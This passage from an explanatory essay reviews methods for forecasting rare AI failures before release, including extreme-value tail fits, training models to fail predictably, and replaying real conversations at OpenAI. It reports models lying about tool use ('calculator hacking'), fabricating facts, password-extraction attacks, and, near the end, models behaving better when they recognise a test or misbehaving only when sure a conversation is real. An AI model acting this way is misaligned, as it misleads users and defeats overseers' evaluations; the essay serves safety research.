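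ARC also wants to train a model until its estimated probability of catastrophe is acceptably small, a use that doesn't require the estimates to match real-world rates. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers already do. An estimate based on activations could provide a training signal even when no one can find a bad input. The essay calls this promising and says experiments with much simpler tools would be worthwhile, but warns that training could exploit errors in the estimate. With the quadratic decomposition, for instance, training might make extreme values of a and b occur together more often. The recombined samples would hardly change, because the method ignores which a came with which b, so the estimate would stay low while the real failure rate rose.

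## Can a small test forecast failures across a deployment?

A developer about to release a model may have a thousand test queries and expect millions of real ones. The highest failure rate among millions of queries is usually much higher than the highest among a thousand, so knowing the failure rate on each test query isn't enough to forecast failures in deployment. The developer can extrapolate from the test queries with the highest failure rates, or make the test resemble the deployment as closely as possible.

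### Extrapolating from the ten worst queries

Jones and colleagues extrapolate in four steps:

1. Estimate the per-query rate p of each test query.
2. Convert each rate to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and has no upper limit.
3. Take the ten highest scores and pair each with the logarithm of S, the share of test queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, and extend it to shares too small for the test to contain.

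In a deployment of n queries, the worst one should be roughly a one-in-n query. Setting S to 1/n and solving for the score gives

ψ_n = −(ln n + b)/a, and so p_n = exp(−exp(−ψ_n))

(The formula printed in the paper has the wrong sign in front of b.)

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The highest rate is one in a million and the tenth highest is one in 100 million. A line through those two points has a ≈ −8.0 and b ≈ −27.9.

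| Queries, n | −ln p of the one-in-n query | Score ψ | Rate p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (observed) | 18.4 | −2.91 | 0.00000001 |
| 1,000 (observed) | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
| 10,000 | 10.4 | −2.34 | 0.00003 |
| 100,000 | 7.8 | −2.05 | 0.0004 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.8 | −1.76 | 0.003 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries cuts −ln p by a quarter, where p is the highest failure rate among those queries. The forecast rate for the worst of 100,000 queries is therefore about 400 times the highest rate in the test, even though no test query came close to producing a failure.

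The developer can use the same line to forecast the other two measures of deployment risk. For the behaviour frequency, the developer finds the n at which the rate reaches the chosen threshold. Here, about one query in 6.6 million would have a rate above 1%. For the aggregate risk, the developer simulates deployments, taking most of the rates from the test and the highest ones from the line.

### Why the tail might be straight

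The method relies on *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores lead to one of these, the *Gumbel distribution*, for which the probability of exceeding x is

1 − exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/β)) ≈ e^(−(x−μ)/β) for large x

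The logarithm of this probability is −x/β + μ/β, which is a straight line.

They expect a Gumbel distribution on this scale by analogy with training. When developers train a language model with more computation, its average −ln p on real text falls as a power of the amount used. Drawing more queries and keeping the worst is also a kind of optimisation, so −ln p for the worst query might fall as a power of n. The straight line implies this power law, but the analogy doesn't prove that it holds.

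The theory doesn't guarantee a straight line over the range that matters, either. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) points out that the maximum of draws from a bell curve also tends towards a Gumbel distribution, but the logarithm of a bell curve's tail keeps bending downwards. Researchers therefore need to check by experiment whether a model's failures follow a straight line.

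### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. The team also made forecasts for its multiple-choice experiment with system prompts, which tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet for seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere.

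They compared the tail fit with a simpler forecast that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Tail fit | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, one fixed harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, one telltale keyword | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, one fixed harmful sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
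| Worst-query risk, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choices | 1.05 | 4.10 |

For the fixed sentences, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have been off by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 did better, with 86% within a factor of ten. The tail fit's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the bell curve's were too low 72% of the time. A low forecast could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

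The tiny error for misaligned choices is less impressive because some test prompts already made the model favour the misaligned answer. When no test prompt had pushed that answer's probability above 0.5, the error was 0.19 for the tail fit and 0.28 for the bell curve. When the team averaged over sets of ten questions, the two methods were about equally accurate.

The smaller experiment with sampled responses used Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were typically off by a factor of 1.5, while estimates that assumed the worst test query would remain the worst were off by a factor of three. When the highest rate passed 0.5 only in the larger set, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time.

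The longest extrapolations covered about three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion would cover six, and the forecast would still depend on ten scores. Jones and colleagues argue that reaching billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but the distance on that plot is twice what they tested.

### Forecasting without a fitted tail

Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst query, using the rates that importance sampling gave them for 7,725 paraphrased requests. They put 30% of the paraphrases in a test set and treated the rest as a deployment. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with a rate of at most τ, the probability that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

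1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if one test query in 1,000 has a rate above 0.1, a deployment of 5,000 queries has a 99% chance of including at least one such query. The forecasts closely matched the results for the held-out paraphrases.

The paper presents this as an application of extreme value theory, but the method uses the observed distribution of rates directly and doesn't fit a tail. It therefore assigns zero probability to any rate above the highest in the test. It worked here partly because the deployment was only 2.3 times the size of the test. The split was also random, and each request had 25 paraphrases, so almost every request in the deployment had a paraphrase in the test. The result gives little evidence about topics the test doesn't cover.

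They also say that their estimates can predict average harm, though their experiment covers only the worst case. The natural forecast of the average is the mean rate in the test, but this could be far too low if most of the risk comes from a few queries the test missed.

### Too high by default, too low when it matters

Schwarzer and Niekum worked out that forecasts from the tail fit are too high on average, even if the tail is perfectly straight. With ten scores and a hundredfold extrapolation, the average forecast is what you would expect for a deployment 4.6 times as large. The multiple is 2.2 for a tenfold extrapolation and 9.6 for a thousandfold one.

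One cause is that the fit does not account for random variation in the ten scores. This variation makes the fitted line too flat, so the forecast score climbs too quickly as n grows. The error is fairly safe, since it makes a developer too cautious.

The shape of the tail can increase or reverse this bias. If scores run into an upper limit, the line overshoots, and if the tail is heavier than the line implies, the forecast can be too low. Schwarzer and Niekum looked at several scores on WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. When they extrapolated tenfold, the average overshoot on a toxicity score was about three times what a straight tail would produce. On another score, the total improbability of a text, the forecasts were too low on average, so no single correction would fix both.

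The most dangerous error comes from a rare group of high-risk inputs that the test misses. If such inputs make up a share ε of all queries, the probability that a test of m queries contains none and a deployment of n queries contains at least one is

(1−ε)^m × [1 − (1−ε)^n]

If the rare group makes up a fraction ε = 1/10,000 of queries, there is about a 90% chance that a test of 1,000 queries contains none of them while a deployment of 100,000 contains at least one. The ten highest test scores then all come from ordinary queries and may lie on a perfectly straight line. Extending that line correctly forecasts the worst ordinary query but doesn't account for the rare group. Adjusting the forecast afterwards doesn't help much, because two models with the same test scores can have very different rare groups.

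### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make forecasts more accurate, instead of changing the forecasting method. At each training step, they randomly divide a pool of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, and use the test set to forecast scores on the deployment set. They then adjust the model to reduce the squared error between the forecast and actual scores. They redraw the division at each step because, when it was fixed, the model learned to raise its scores on the particular inputs in the test set.

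A model can also become predictable by failing on ordinary inputs as often as on rare ones, but it would then be useless. To prevent this, the training blocks any part of an update that would directly raise the risk on an input, and adds a penalty to keep the model close to its original behaviour.

The first trial was a password game with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model. The system prompt contained a one-word password and an instruction not to reveal it. Most user prompts were moderately difficult attempts to extract the password, but about 0.3% contained text that an algorithm had optimised against the model. A test of 44 prompts usually included none of the optimised ones, while a deployment of 891 included about three.

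On passwords held out of training, the typical forecast error fell from about 1.8 to 0.3 powers of ten. The probability of leaking the password on the worst prompt fell by about 40 powers of ten. Ordinary training against leaks made the model just as safe, but improved the forecasts less and changed the model's answers to unrelated prompts over 100 times as much.

The second trial used a program that had to cross an eight-by-eight grid without stepping on traps. Nearly all grids had no traps, but about one in 650 was full of them. The risk score was how much reward the program lost compared with the best possible route. The training method being tested cut the squared forecast error 14-fold, about the same as ordinary training did. A simple correction fitted to the training examples increased the reduction to 52-fold for the tested method and 26-fold for ordinary training.

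These are small demonstrations, and in a three-run test on the larger Qwen3-8B, squared error improved by a factor of only 1.4. The original model's forecasts were already better, which left less to improve. More fundamentally, the training pools contained the rare group, and the held-out examples used new passwords with the same kinds of attack. The experiments therefore show that a developer can repair a known weakness and make its effects predictable, but not that the training helps with a group of inputs nobody has found.

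### Replaying real conversations

The other approach reduces the chance of missing a group by testing on real user messages. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take a random sample of conversations with the previous model, from users who allow it, and remove identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, have the new model write the next response, and use a judge to flag misbehaviour. The share of flagged responses is the forecast.

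The June 2026 study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. Its main test covered 20 categories of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. The team improved its simulation after the model's release but finalised the forecasts before looking at the production results. The table shows flagged responses per 100,000 turns for eight categories.

| Category | Previous model in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
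|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Remarks about being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

Of the simulation's 20 forecasts, 15 were within a factor of two of the production rate, compared with 13 when assuming that nothing would change. On the team's planned statistical test, the simulation did no better overall than that assumption, mainly because its forecasts for fabricated facts and calculator hacking were far off.

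Simulation was more useful when behaviour changed. It beat the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. It also predicted the direction of change better than OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Across three releases, rates of disallowed content, such as hate or extremism, changed by at least that factor 13 times. Simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the usual tests predicted seven.

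OpenAI uses the same judge before and after release, so the judge's mistakes can largely cancel out in these comparisons. The study therefore shows that OpenAI can forecast how often its judge will flag a response, which may differ from how often the model misbehaves.

### The trouble with simulated tools

In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would do this was 21 times too low. To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Since the users and the model were the same, any difference from production had to come from the simulation. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors, and with a perfect one, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the problem was a mismatch in the software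 that generated the responses, and they have since fixed it.

Agents that edit files and contact other services are harder to simulate, because the results of their actions depend on the state of those files and services at the time, which the developer often can't recreate. Testing an unreleased model on live systems instead could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent.

The team had another language model make up the tools' replies, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. The simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool replies and read-only versions of network services. A version of GPT-5.4 then compared real sessions with simulated ones and tried to pick out the real ones. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which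 is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This result is encouraging, but a session can look real without leading the model to misbehave at the rate it would in deployment. The original session also helps less when the new model does something its predecessor didn't, which is the case that most interests a developer looking for new kinds of misbehaviour.

### Can outsiders do the same?

Outside auditors without access to OpenAI's conversations can use WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations with five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, and compared the results with production rates in 19 categories. Although the conversations were two to three years old, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the production rate. The replay also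 reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared, at a rate similar to production.

The lowest nonzero rate this sample can show is one in 100,000, or a single flagged response. By the rule of three, a behaviour needs a rate of about three in 100,000 to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

Forecast errors were about 37 times as large for six categories connected with tool use or long tasks as for the others. WildChat contains little of that kind of work, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. An outside auditor would usually have to work without seeing the models' reasoning, but hiding it from the judge raised the average error on misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

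Neither version reliably catches the rarest failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has a 90% chance of missing it. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and reweighting the results. A developer could also estimate the probability of failure for each replayed conversation and extrapolate from the highest estimates. This would combine realistic queries with the tail fit, but neither team tested it.

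### What breaks a forecast

All these methods assume that future queries resemble past ones. Williams and colleagues found that in a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models. Some of that weekly variation may come from changes to the system prompt, but the finding suggests that developers should replay recent conversations. New features could cause larger shifts, because people will use them for tasks that no old conversation contains. The simulation also replaces only one response, so it doesn't show how users would adapt to the new model over a longer exchange.

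Attackers adapt quickly, but Jones and colleagues assume that each query is drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and they leave adaptive attackers to future work. In the worked example, the worst of 100,000 queries causes a failure at a rate of only 0.0004, but an attacker can repeat or reword it until the model fails. A forecast based on ordinary use is therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do. Sampling queries from the attacker's own method would make the forecast more relevant, but it would still fail if the attacker switched to a better method.

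Even if the users stay the same, a model that behaves better when it recognises a test will make every measured failure rate too low, and extrapolating from those rates will carry the error into estimates of rarer failures. Tests that replay real conversations are much harder to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own sessions, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of sessions from each group of conventional tests, 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

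Those figures cover ordinary chat, where a replay looks almost exactly like the original. An agent has many more chances to detect an inconsistency, such as a file that doesn't match an earlier reply, and a more capable model may detect ones that GPT-5.4 missed. A model that misbehaves only when it is highly confident that a conversation is real could also do so once in a million conversations without visibly changing these percentages.
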